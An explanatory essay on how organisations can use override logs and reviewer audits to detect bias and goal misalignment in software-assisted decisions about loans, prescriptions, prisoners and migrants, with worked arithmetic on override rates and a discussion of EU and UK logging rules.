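# Override Logs and Reviewer Audits as Evidence of Bias in AI-Assisted Decisions

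## What an override is and what it might reveal

Many organisations use software to recommend decisions about people and leave the final decision to a member of staff. Lenders do so with loan applications, hospitals with prescriptions, courts with bail and sentencing, and employers with job applicants. Staff sometimes decide against the recommendation, which is called an override. Organisations that record overrides can search them for patterns, such as a branch that reverses refusals more often than the others, or a kind of patient for whom doctors keep dismissing the same warning. Auditors use these patterns to look for signs that the software is biased or is designed for the wrong goal. The patterns are hard to interpret because each override is evidence about the software, the person and the procedure at once.

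A woman applies for a car loan. The lender's scoring formula awards points for her credit record, her debts and her time in her present job, and they total 610. The lender's cut-off is 640, so the loan officer sees a recommendation to refuse. He reads the rest of her file, finds that she missed payments only during a documented illness from which she has since recovered, and approves the loan.

The formula and the software that runs it are the *tool*, and "refuse" is its *recommendation* in this case. The score of 610 is an estimate of risk. It leads to a recommendation only when compared with a cut-off, which the lender chooses by weighing extra approvals against extra losses. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat the choice of threshold as a question of values, because no data can settle whether a 35% chance of reoffending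 should count as high risk. The officer is the *reviewer*, who can accept or change the recommendation, and his approval is the *override*. Lenders call an approval below the cut-off a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override. The *override log* records the recommendations and the reviewers' decisions, with any reasons they give. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a reviewer saw.

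This applies to simple systems as well as advanced AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers both rule-based and machine-learning systems because the person checking the output faces much the same task with either.

Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, called "override" a misnomer in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, a series of essays from the early 2000s. He argued that mortgage scoring sorts applicants into Yes, No and Maybe, and that the Maybes go to an underwriter because the model cannot settle them. An underwriter who approves a Maybe is therefore not contradicting the model. If a lender uses its tool this way, many departures from the score are to be expected, and their number alone is little evidence of faults in the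 tool.

In hospitals, by contrast, an override can be mistaken for an acceptance. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, examined drug warnings in an emergency department in Seoul. Some physicians withdrew an order after a warning and later entered the same order again. A log that stops at the withdrawal shows an accepted warning, even though the patient got the drug. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

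### An older practice with a new use

Lenders were tracking overrides well before today's AI. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC told managers at the US national banks it supervises to review how overrides performed, and dated the first scoring models to more than fifty years earlier. The agency withdrew that bulletin in April 2026 with *Model Risk Management* (2026). Hospitals encountered overrides through prescribing software that warns physicians about doses, allergies and drug interactions, and lets them dismiss the warnings.

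People in banking and clinical AI have drawn nearly opposite lessons from overrides. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, tells examiners in a credit card manual whose text dates from 2007 to expect "considerable caution" with overrides where a scoring system predicts losses well and reflects the bank's appetite for risk. On this view, a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, argues against treating overrides as failures to be minimised. It says that a clinician who weighs a recommendation against her knowledge of the patient, and then acts differently, has stated an expert preference for one action over another given the patient's state. Developers train language models on comparisons of the same form.

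Each lesson depends on a condition that readers cannot confirm from the log. The FDIC's caution holds only if the tool predicts well. The clinical argument holds only if the clinician considered the recommendation, but the log entry is the same when a clinician dismisses it out of habit.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems, to guard against risks that technical safeguards leave, though the Act's duties for these systems do not yet apply. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output, as a radiologist does with an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, someone watches results across many cases and has the tool retrained or the task redesigned. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties,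 as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. The override log connects real-time and systemic oversight, since reviewers produce it case by case and auditors read it in bulk. But Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can add its own errors and biases, so an auditor cannot use the reviewers' decisions as the standard for judging the tool.

### The four possible events

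A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or overrides it. For a tool that has recommended refusing a loan, that gives four possible events:

| | Officer accepts the refusal | Officer overrides and lends |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | The lender avoids a loan that would have gone bad | The borrower defaults |
| **Recommendation wrong** | The lender turns away someone who would have repaid | The borrower repays |

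An override log records whether the officer accepted the recommendation, but not whether he should have accepted it.

Three quantities describe what is missing. The *tool error rate* is the share of recommendations that are wrong by the decision's own standard. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they override. Together they fix the override rate:

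override rate = (tool error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − tool error rate) × false override rate)

The log gives the left-hand side of this equation, but very different values on the right can produce the same result. Two lenders might each have a tool that issues 1,000 recommendations and officers who override 100 of them, a rate of 10%. At the first lender, 100 recommendations are wrong, and the officers override exactly those. At the second, 200 are wrong, and the officers override 20 of them along with 80 of the 800 correct ones, a tenth of each group. The first lender ends with no wrong decisions, while the second ends with 260, more than the 200 it would have had without any review.

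An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to fill in the rows. Park and colleagues had clinicians review patients' records and judge separately whether each warning was appropriate and whether the physician responded appropriately. They classified the events as successful alerts, justifiable overrides, nonadherence (the physician ignores a sound warning) or unintended adverse consequences (the physician follows a bad one). They also kept a category for cases that nobody could decide, because the system in Seoul did not collect physicians' reasons.

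It can also be hard to establish whether a recommendation was "right" or "wrong". When a tool reports a present fact, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, there is a truth to check it against. Predictions are harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a tool that gives ten people a 70% chance of reoffending may be accurate if seven of them reoffend, and the three who do not are no proof of a mistake. Loan refusals are harder still, because a person who never receives the loan never gets the chance to repay it. The table also assumes a choice between two options. When there are many, as with drug doses or sentence lengths, a reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation and replace it with another wrong decision.

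### Where a pattern can come from

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi model how a judge and a tool come to differ. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that the tool never receives, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. f and g may also give the same facts different weight, and the decision can serve aims other than prediction, such as deterrence and retribution. A judge might therefore depart from a recommendation because she knew more, because she was tired, because she thought a prior conviction mattered less than the formula implied, or because she wanted the sentence to punish.

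Over many cases, such differences form patterns, and one pattern can have several different causes. Suppose a lender's officers reverse refusals far more often in one district than in the rest of the city.

- The tool may be faulty: if the score leaves out rent payments, and many people in the district have no other credit history, it will recommend refusing applicants who would repay.
- The reviewers may be biased or inconsistent: officers may excuse a late payment there that they would hold against anyone else, or one lenient officer may happen to handle most of the district's files.
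- The procedure may be poor: the district's branch may allow an hour for each refused file while the other branches allow ten minutes.
- The tool may have the wrong goal: it may rank applicants by their chance of default when the lender cares about the money it loses, so that officers in a district of small loans approve people whose default would cost little.

Any of these causes could leave the same entries in the log, but they call for different remedies. A lender that guesses wrong may retrain its officers when it should have rebuilt its score. Even specialists in the same field start from different guesses. The editors of the St. Louis series told contributors that frequent overrides would suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, one of the contributors, looked first to risk factors missing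 from the score, and on his account the lender should redevelop it. If the mismatch is with the lender's objectives, however, adding factors will only make the score better at predicting the wrong outcome.

Procedure can suppress overrides as well as produce them. The EDPS describes a profiling algorithm that Poland's public employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were allowed to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A low override rate in such an office is poor evidence that the categories were right.

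The sources can also combine. An officer may notice that the score treats renters unfairly but correct it only for the renters he likes. His overrides are then good evidence of both a fault in the tool and his own bias.

### Two senses of bias, and misalignment

"Bias" covers two separate complaints, one of which is about error rates. A lending tool can err by recommending refusal for people who would repay or approval for people who would not. If it wrongly recommends refusing 10 of every 100 reliable applicants in one group and 30 of every 100 in another, it is biased in the sense that its error rates differ between groups. Researchers use the term "equalized odds" for the condition in which each kind of error is equally common across groups.

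Philosophers disagree about how much such a gap matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mathematical result behind the dispute. If two groups differ in how often their members repay, an imperfect tool cannot in general both equalise the error rates and give each score the same meaning in both groups. Some philosophers hold that fairness requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups, while others put more weight on who bears the errors. Unequal error rates found in an audit need explaining, and the explanation may or may not be an injustice.

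The other complaint is that like cases get unlike treatment. Two applicants match in everything the lender's policy counts as relevant, but only one gets the loan. People tend to disagree about what makes cases alike. Two people may be alike because they have the same score, or because they would in fact behave the same way, and according to the encyclopedia, the maxim of treating like cases alike fits either reading. An auditor has to say which facts count before comparing any files.

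Either sense of bias can occur without the other. A score that ignores rent treats identical files identically, but it may still wrongly turn away reliable applicants much more often in a group whose members mostly rent. Conversely, officers might forgive missed payments by men and short credit histories among women. Men and women could then be wrongly refused at the same rate, although a man and a woman with the same file would get different answers. Either kind of bias can be in the tool, in the reviewers' judgments, or only in the final decisions they produce together. For example, a tool's error rates may be equal across groups, but the final error rates can differ if reviewers overturn refusals for only one group.

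*Systematic misalignment* is a different fault, a lasting gap between what the tool optimises and what the decision is meant to achieve. A tool can predict its target accurately, and equally well for every group, and still make wrong recommendations if that target doesn't match the decision's purpose. The FDIC's manual notes, for example, that credit scores generally predict the chance of default well but the size of the loss poorly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US banking regulators issued jointly in April 2026, says more generally that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

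An auditor can find bias by comparing groups or similar cases, but finding misalignment requires comparing the tool's target with the purpose of the decision, which someone must have stated. The two faults can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a district where most loans are small is also home to most of the city's recent immigrants, a tool that predicts default when the lender cares about losses will wrongly reject immigrants more often than other applicants. The auditor will first see this as a gap in error rates between groups, but equalising the rates would not change the tool's target.

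## What organisations record, and how the form shapes the record

How well an auditor can separate these causes depends on what the organisation recorded when the reviewer decided. In a bare log, the entry for the car loan might read "refusal overridden, 4 March". A usable log has nine fields, shown here with possible entries for the same loan.

| Field | Entry for the car loan | Question that has no answer without it |
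|---|---|---|
| Case | Application number; income, debts and credit record on 4 March | Did applicants with similar files get similar decisions? |
| Tool version | Scorecard 7, cut-off 640 | Did overrides rise because the tool changed? |
| Score and recommendation | 610, refuse | Do officers override close to the cut-off or far below it? |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, credit report, hospital letter | Did the officer have facts that the tool lacked? |
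| Reviewer | Officer 14 | Do all officers override such cases, or only one? |
| Time spent | 22 minutes | Could the officer have read the file? |
| Decision | Approve | Did the officer follow the recommendation? |
| Reason | Missed payments fell within an illness | What did the officer think was wrong with the recommendation? |
| Later outcome | No missed payment after 24 months | Was the override right? |

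The case field has to preserve the facts as they stood on the day of the decision. Credit records keep changing, and an auditor who opens the applicant's current file may judge the officer on facts the officer never had. The case number also connects events at different times. In the Seoul emergency department, for example, a log could show that a physician had re-entered a withdrawn order only if it linked both orders to the same patient. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, requires systems to support this kind of tracing where it is needed to manage risk and is technically feasible.

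An auditor who wants to compare groups also has to know which group each person belongs to. European law restricts the use of much of this information, such as ethnicity or health. The EU's AI Act originally let the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them, process such data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, because their actions can cause bias too. The permission applies only in exceptional cases where processing the data is strictly necessary, so a lender can't simply add an ethnicity column to its log.

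The tool's version includes its cut-off. Suppose a lender raises the cut-off from 620 to 640. The tool now recommends refusing applicants who score 630, and the log records officers who still lend to them as overriding it, although neither the formula nor the officers' judgment has changed. With a fixed formula, an auditor who has the version and the facts can work out the recommendation again. With generative AI, the log has to store the output itself, because the same request can produce different results. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes accounts from practitioners who struggle to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. An organisation in that position may not know that its tool has changed.

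The log needs to include the score as well as the recommendation, partly because a score can have effects of its own. The UK Home Office uses an Electronic Monitoring Review Tool for people on immigration bail with GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International, a charity that campaigns on data and surveillance, the tool recommends whether a person should keep the tag or move to a handheld device that checks fingerprints. It also produces a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before the person can switch. Officials' part in the score seems to be limited to entering information and checking whether the time has run out. If the log held only their responses to the recommendations, an auditor would not see that the score had already set the minimum period.

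Knowing what a reviewer saw helps explain an override. The officer who approved the car loan had read a hospital letter that the formula never received, so his override points to missing information. If he had looked only at the credit record, his override would point to his giving the late payments less weight than the formula did. An auditor can tell these cases apart only if the log shows which documents he opened.

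Screen layout can also affect how closely a reviewer looks at each case. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from hiring in which software sorts candidates into green, amber and red. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls these rejections rubber-stamped and treats them as decisions made solely by the software. In a log of final decisions, accepting a green candidate and rejecting a red one would look equally considered. Recording the time spent on each would help expose cursory rejections, because four seconds is too short to read an application. Forty minutes is weaker evidence of careful review, since the manager may have left the file open while doing something else.

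A code number is enough to identify the reviewer, provided someone can trace it back when necessary. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, tells organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Without the code, the organisation would have to reopen every reviewer's cases to find the bad decisions. The decision field should keep every change as well as the final decision, so that an officer who approves, hesitates and then refuses can be distinguished from one who accepted the refusal at once.

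The reason field is the only one that depends on the reviewer's own account, and its quality varies. The outcome usually arrives last and from another source, such as the lender's accounts department, so someone has to match it to the original entry. Rao and colleagues include a lack of reference data among the barriers to monitoring, citing research which found that true outcomes are often late, expensive or unobtainable.

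### Accepted recommendations and changes outside the log

An organisation that records only overrides, because they look like the exceptions, can't calculate how often its officers override the tool. Suppose a lender records 40 overridden refusals among renters and 10 among homeowners. If the tool recommended refusing 800 renters and 200 homeowners, officers overrode 5% of refusals in each group, so the higher count for renters doesn't show that the tool is less reliable for them. An auditor also needs the accepted refusals to see whether officers treated similar applicants differently. A loan to a renter who had been ill is evidence of inconsistency only if another renter with the same history was refused one.

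An "accepted" entry can also mean that an officer read the file and clicked "accept", or that no officer opened it and the system applied the recommendation automatically after two days. A log that doesn't separate the two makes the override rate look lower than it is for the recommendations officers reviewed.

Reviewers can also avoid an override by changing the inputs. A loan officer may think that the formula undervalues an applicant's irregular earnings. He can approve the loan against the recommendation and explain why, or he can re-enter the earnings as a higher monthly average, which raises the score to 645 and changes the recommendation to approval. If he re-enters the earnings, the log shows that he agreed with the tool. An auditor can detect the change only if the system keeps the earlier inputs and score.

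An override log can miss decisions that another department changes later. For example, a complaints team may give a rejected applicant the loan without updating the log. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March 2026, covers a related situation, in which someone asks for human review of a significant decision made by software alone. The draft says organisations should record how the human reviewed the decision and analyse the results. If reviewers regularly change challenged decisions, it says, this "may indicate issues" with the system's performance.

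The cautious wording is appropriate because people choose whether to challenge a decision. If a lender's software refuses 5,000 applicants, 50 of them challenge the decision and reviewers reverse 30, the reversal rate is 60%. The software could be wrong very often, or it could be that only people with an obvious error in their files complained. Reviewers found reason to reverse at least 30 of the 5,000 refusals, but this is little evidence about the 4,950 that nobody challenged. An organisation should not add these reversals to the overrides of a reviewer who sees every case before the decision, because the two are different kinds of evidence.

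Even where each department keeps good records, joining them can be difficult. In the NIST report, Rao and colleagues found that logging is often fragmented across separately run infrastructure, which makes it hard to gather the entries and reconstruct what happened. For a lender, the score might be in a vendor's system, the officer's decision in the branch's software and the repayments in a third database. If the vendor identifies cases by a request number and the branch by a customer number, the lender may have recorded every field in the table and still be unable to assemble a complete row. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The workshops collected practitioners' opinions, so they establish that people encounter the problem but not how many organisations have it.

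Override logs cannot capture AI use outside the systems they cover. Participants told Rao and colleagues that staff sometimes use AI services on their personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. A caseworker might paste a file into a private chatbot and then override the official recommendation because of the chatbot's answer. The log would show this as a human disagreeing with the official tool, even though the caseworker had relied on another tool.

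### What the rules require

The ICO comes closest, in its toolkit, to asking for a usable log. It tells organisations to record when and why reviewers override AI decisions. Under a separate heading, about preventing reviewers from introducing errors, it tells them to log "human review decisions", including the considerations behind the final decision. This second instruction covers acceptances as well as overrides, so an organisation that read only the first would miss the need to log acceptances. The ICO also asks for manageable caseloads and lists "mystery shopping" as an optional measure, which uses deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

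The AI Act covers overrides in less detail. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, explains that these logs are meant to help detect risks and significant modifications, let providers monitor their systems after deployment, and let deployers monitor how the systems operate. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the deployers' duties with a short summary, says that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatically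 generated logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

None of these articles requires a reviewer to give a reason for an override. Article 12 requires some logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. A deployer may not always have to record the override itself. The duty to keep logs under Article 26 covers those that the high-risk system generates and the deployer controls. If a loan officer reads the score in one program and enters his decision in another, the decision could fall outside that duty.

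The six-month minimum is also a short time for judging decisions. A car-loan borrower may make payments for a year before defaulting, and a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the entry by then. Article 26 also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and an auditor could argue that this means a longer period for a credit tool. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the other documentation that financial services law requires.

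California sets a longer minimum for employers. Under Civil Rights Council regulations in force since October 2025, they must keep data from automated-decision systems for at least four years. Auditors can therefore examine older decisions, but the records will still lack any reason that a recruiter didn't write down.

The EU duties will apply later than legislators first planned. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amending regulation cites delays in preparing the technical standards that were supposed to show providers how to comply as one reason for the postponement.

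Two of those standards concern logs. The ISO/IEC draft, 24970, gives a "user override event" as an example of what a log entry can record, and it has a section on events that human oversight triggers. But the choice of events depends on a risk assessment, so a provider could conclude that overrides aren't worth logging. In VDE's summary, the required log contents are mostly errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The summary doesn't mention reasons for overrides. According to the draft's introduction, developers often can't know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a serious problem for override data, because nobody can later record what a reviewer saw at the time.

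The international vote on the draft closed on 10 February 2026. The European catalogue lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first of the new deadlines. The other standard, EN 18229-1, was also a draft when VDE described it in December 2025. It covers logging among other requirements for trustworthy AI and refers to 24970 for detail. Its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard, so a provider who follows it would be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

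### IPIC and the effort of disagreeing

The form that collects log entries affects what reviewers do, so even a complete log can mislead. The clearest example is the UK Home Office tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies predefined "business rules" to migrants' records and recommends action in their cases. Officials use the recommendations in decisions on matters such as detention, removal from the country and access to services.

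Privacy International obtained documents about the tool, including training materials for officials, after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the ICO. Its analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, describes a system that requires officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. A rejection also remains open to change for longer than an acceptance.

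Requiring an explanation makes rejection slower. Some officials who have a long queue and only mild doubts about a recommendation will accept it rather than spend several minutes putting those doubts into words. This lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate in the equation for the override rate, because officials drop sound objections along with mistaken ones.

A tedious override form can suppress enough overrides to hide a bad tool. Suppose that officials in two offices would normally override half of all wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones. The first office's tool is wrong in 10% of cases, which gives an override rate of 9.5%. The second office's tool is wrong in 30% of cases, which would give a rate of 18.5%. If the second office then introduces a form so tedious that officials abandon half of their overrides, its rate drops to about 9%, and its officials catch only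 a quarter of the tool's mistakes. An auditor who compared the two offices' override rates would think the tools were about equally good, although the second is wrong three times as often.

The time limits also lower the recorded override rate, because officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Suppose officials handle 1,000 recommendations and at first reject 100. New information then persuades them that 10 of the rejections and 20 of the acceptances were mistaken, but by then they can change only the rejections. The log ends with 90 overrides. If the period for changing acceptances were as long as the period for rejections, it would have 110. There may be a practical reason for the shorter period, since an acceptance can set enforcement action in motion.

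One argument for requiring officials to explain their disagreement with a tool is that, if the tool is usually right, the requirement might make them check their facts and abandon overrides based on a hunch. In the second office, a form that prevented every false override and no sound ones would lower the override rate from 18.5% to 15% and improve the decisions. But no one can tell from a fall in the rate which kind of override disappeared. IPIC's form also doesn't match the effort it requires to the stakes of the decision. When the tool recommends detention, the form requires an explanation from officials who decide against detaining someone but not from those who go ahead.

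An organisation that followed only the ICO's instruction to log overrides "including the reasons why" would record reasons for overrides but not for acceptances. Following the toolkit's broader instruction, to record the considerations behind review decisions in general, would reduce this imbalance. But acceptances usually far outnumber overrides, and officials who must justify every decision may start pasting in stock phrases. An organisation could instead require an explanation for a random share of acceptances, without telling officials in advance which ones. It could also give officials as long to change an acceptance as to change an override.

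The documents show how IPIC's form works, but not how often the form has changed an official's decision. Some evidence about the resulting records comes from Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm, Duncan Lewis, represents people in cases where the Home Office used the tool. In a statement that Privacy International published, he complained that the Home Office's records lacked detail and said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations "without any reasons given". Bloom speaks for one side in these disputes, but one would expect reasons to be missing when the form doesn't prompt officials to give them.

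In the Guardian article *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say*, Booth (2024) reported the government's reply to such criticism, which was that IPIC makes work more efficient by prioritising it and that a human remains responsible for each decision. The Home Office has also resisted disclosing which decisions the tool makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants could use the information to submit false details and get a favourable result. Privacy International answers that a general list of the recommendations wouldn't reveal how the tool arrives at them.

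The reply about human responsibility doesn't address how the form affects officials' choices. By the ICO's reasoning about the hiring manager, a person who accepts a recommendation after only a glance has not meaningfully made the decision. A log of how long officials spent on each case, and what they considered before accepting the recommendation, would help to settle whether this happens with IPIC.

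On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a formal complaint with the ICO about IPIC and the ankle-tag tool. On its page *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, it alleges that human review is inadequate and that some decisions may therefore be solely automated, in breach of UK data protection law. It also alleges that the Home Office keeps some of the migrants' data for longer than it can justify. Both charges can be true, because an authority can hold too much information about the people it decides on without holding enough about how its officials decided.

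Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating and that the charity wanted an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. It also reported that officials used the ankle-tag tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint still listed no outcome.

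## Override rates by score, group and time

Once a log holds acceptances as well as overrides, an auditor can turn it into rates, starting with the overall rate and the rate in each direction. Lenders have the most settled way of counting by direction. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC observed that software vendors broadly agreed on what low-side and high-side overrides were but measured their frequency differently, and it recommended one formula for each:

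low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ applicants who scored below the cut-off

high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ applicants who scored above the cut-off

An auditor can compare two lenders' override rates only if both lenders used the same denominator. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender and 4,000 of them score below the cut-off. Officers approve 400 of those 4,000 and refuse 300 of the 6,000 who scored above it. The low-side rate is 10%, the high-side rate is 5% and the overall override rate is 7%. Dividing the 400 low-side approvals by all approvals would give 6.6%, and dividing them by all applications would give 4%.

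Some banks replace the single cut-off with a grey area, a band of scores such as 190 to 210. An analyst decides every application in the band, and the bank leaves those cases out of its override figures. This fits Longhofer's view that an underwriter who approves a Maybe does not contradict the score. The OCC called the practice inappropriate and told banks to count overrides from the top of the band, since decisions there help show how well the score works for marginal applicants. Counting the band can raise the override rate several times over. If analysts approve 60 of 2,000 applicants below the band and 600 of 1,000 within it, the low-side rate is 3% when the band is excluded and 22% when it is included.

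Direction matters because overrides that help people and overrides that harm them can cancel out in the overall rate. Here is a lender with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups:

| | Approved below the cut-off | Refused above the cut-off | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 60 of 500 (12%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 8% |
| Renters | 20 of 500 (4%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 8% |

Officers override the tool equally often for homeowners and renters, but their overrides give homeowners 40 more loans than the tool recommended and renters 40 fewer. The US Department of Justice alleged a similar pattern against Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which settled in 1999. The bank scored applications for home improvement loans with its own formula and gave loan officers broad discretion to depart from it. Black applicants were significantly more likely than white applicants to be turned down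 with a score above the cut-off, and significantly less likely to get a loan with a score below it. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Implications of Credit Scoring Systems* uses the case to explain why examiners should analyse approvals below the cut-off separately from denials above it.

Overrides of prison security ratings also need to be separated by direction. According to figures in the Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, staff override the security level indicated by a rating scale for about a quarter of Black prisoners, placing 16% at a lower level and 9% at a higher one. The combined 25% would not show whether staff mostly raised or lowered these prisoners' security levels.

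### How equal rates can hide unequal errors

The equation for the override rate follows from counting. Let a tool issue N recommendations with a tool error rate of *e*. At a catch rate of *c*, reviewers override *e* × *c* × N wrong recommendations. At a false override rate of *f*, they also override (1 − *e*) × *f* × N correct ones. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

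The equation holds regardless of how reviewers think, for any set of cases in which each recommendation is either right or wrong. The set can be the cases from one group of applicants, one range of scores or one month.

| | Tool error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Wrong final decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 65 |
| Group B | 30% | 30% | 5% | 12.5% | 245 |
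| Group C | 10% | 80% | 15% | 21.5% | 155 |

In group A, the tool makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and reviewers override 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 correct ones. In group B, it makes 300 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and reviewers override 90 of them along with 35 of the 700 correct ones. Reviewers make 125 overrides in each group, although the tool is wrong three times as often for group B. Group B also ends up with almost four times as many wrong final decisions.

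A pattern like group B's could easily arise. If a score is inaccurate for people with short credit histories, the officer's files on them may also contain little information that would help the officer catch the mistakes.

Groups A and C show the opposite problem. The tool errs equally often for both groups, and reviewers catch its errors equally well, but reviewers reverse correct recommendations three times as often in group C. These mistaken reversals explain why the override rate is 12.5% in group A and 21.5% in group C, so an auditor would be wrong to take the gap as a sign that the tool was worse for group C.

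Rearranging the equation shows when the override rate responds to the tool at all:

override rate = *f* + *e* × (*c* − *f*)

The tool's error rate, *e*, affects the override rate only through the difference between the catch rate, *c*, and the false override rate, *f*. This difference measures how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones. With a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 5%, a rise of ten percentage points in the tool's error rate raises the override rate by 7.5 points. With a catch rate of 30% and the same false override rate, the increase is 2.5 points. If reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, the tool could get much worse without changing the override rate. An auditor who could estimate *c* and *f* separately, for instance with test cases whose answers are known, could calculate *e* from the override rate.

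### Score bands and case mix

Reviewers override some kinds of case more often than others, so two groups can have different override rates just because their cases differ. Suppose reviewers override 30% of recommendations in borderline cases, where the score is close to the cut-off, and 5% in clear ones, regardless of group. If 20% of one group's cases are borderline, its override rate is 10%. If 60% of another group's cases are borderline, its rate is 20%.

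The usual correction is to calculate the override rate within each score band and then apply the same mix of cases to every group. If 40% of each group's cases were borderline, both groups in the example would have a rate of 15%, and the gap would disappear. The correction can also reveal a gap that the overall rate hides. Suppose officers overrode only 15% of borderline recommendations and 2.5% of clear ones for the second group. Its overall rate would be 10%, the same as the first group's, but officers would be overriding half as often in each band. If most overrides reversed refusals, the second group would be getting half as much help as people with similar scores in the first.

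Override rates by score band can also reveal patterns unrelated to group. A Government of Canada study examined women who entered federal prisons in 2018 and 2019, where staff used a risk score to help refer them to rehabilitation programmes. Overall, 85% of referrals matched the score, but staff moved 21% of the women in the high-intensity band down to a moderate programme and 26% of those in the "engagement only" band up to one. Both sets of overrides were towards the middle, perhaps because the score exaggerated differences between the women or because staff were reluctant to use the extremes. The rates are consistent with either explanation.

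An auditor who has adjusted for the number of borderline cases still needs to look at how those cases were handled. In the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, several US regulators told examiners that discrimination is more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. Loan officers have more discretion over these applicants, and how much they help an applicant may affect the result. In one example, a lender discusses an adverse credit report with a white couple, learns that a court judgment against them is no longer valid and approves their loan, but refuses a minority couple with a similar problem without discussing it with them.

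Score bands need to be narrow enough that the cases in each are alike. In a band from 600 to 639, one group's applicants may cluster near 605 and another's near 635, so that a difference in scores looks like a difference in treatment. But narrower bands contain fewer cases, so chance affects the override rates more. An auditor who compares two groups in each of five bands every month for a year makes 60 comparisons. If the statistical test gives a false alarm one time in twenty, it will flag about three of them even when officers treat the groups identically.

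### Rates over time

The number of cases determines how often an auditor can usefully recalculate an override rate. If the underlying rate is 12.5%, an office that handles 40 recommendations a month should expect five overrides, but chance will put most months between one and nine, or about 2% to 23%. In an office that handles 4,000 a month, most months will fall between about 11.5% and 13.5%. In its bulletin, the OCC therefore asked large lenders for quarterly or even monthly reports on their scoring models, but accepted that smaller lenders might need six to twelve months or more to collect enough loans.

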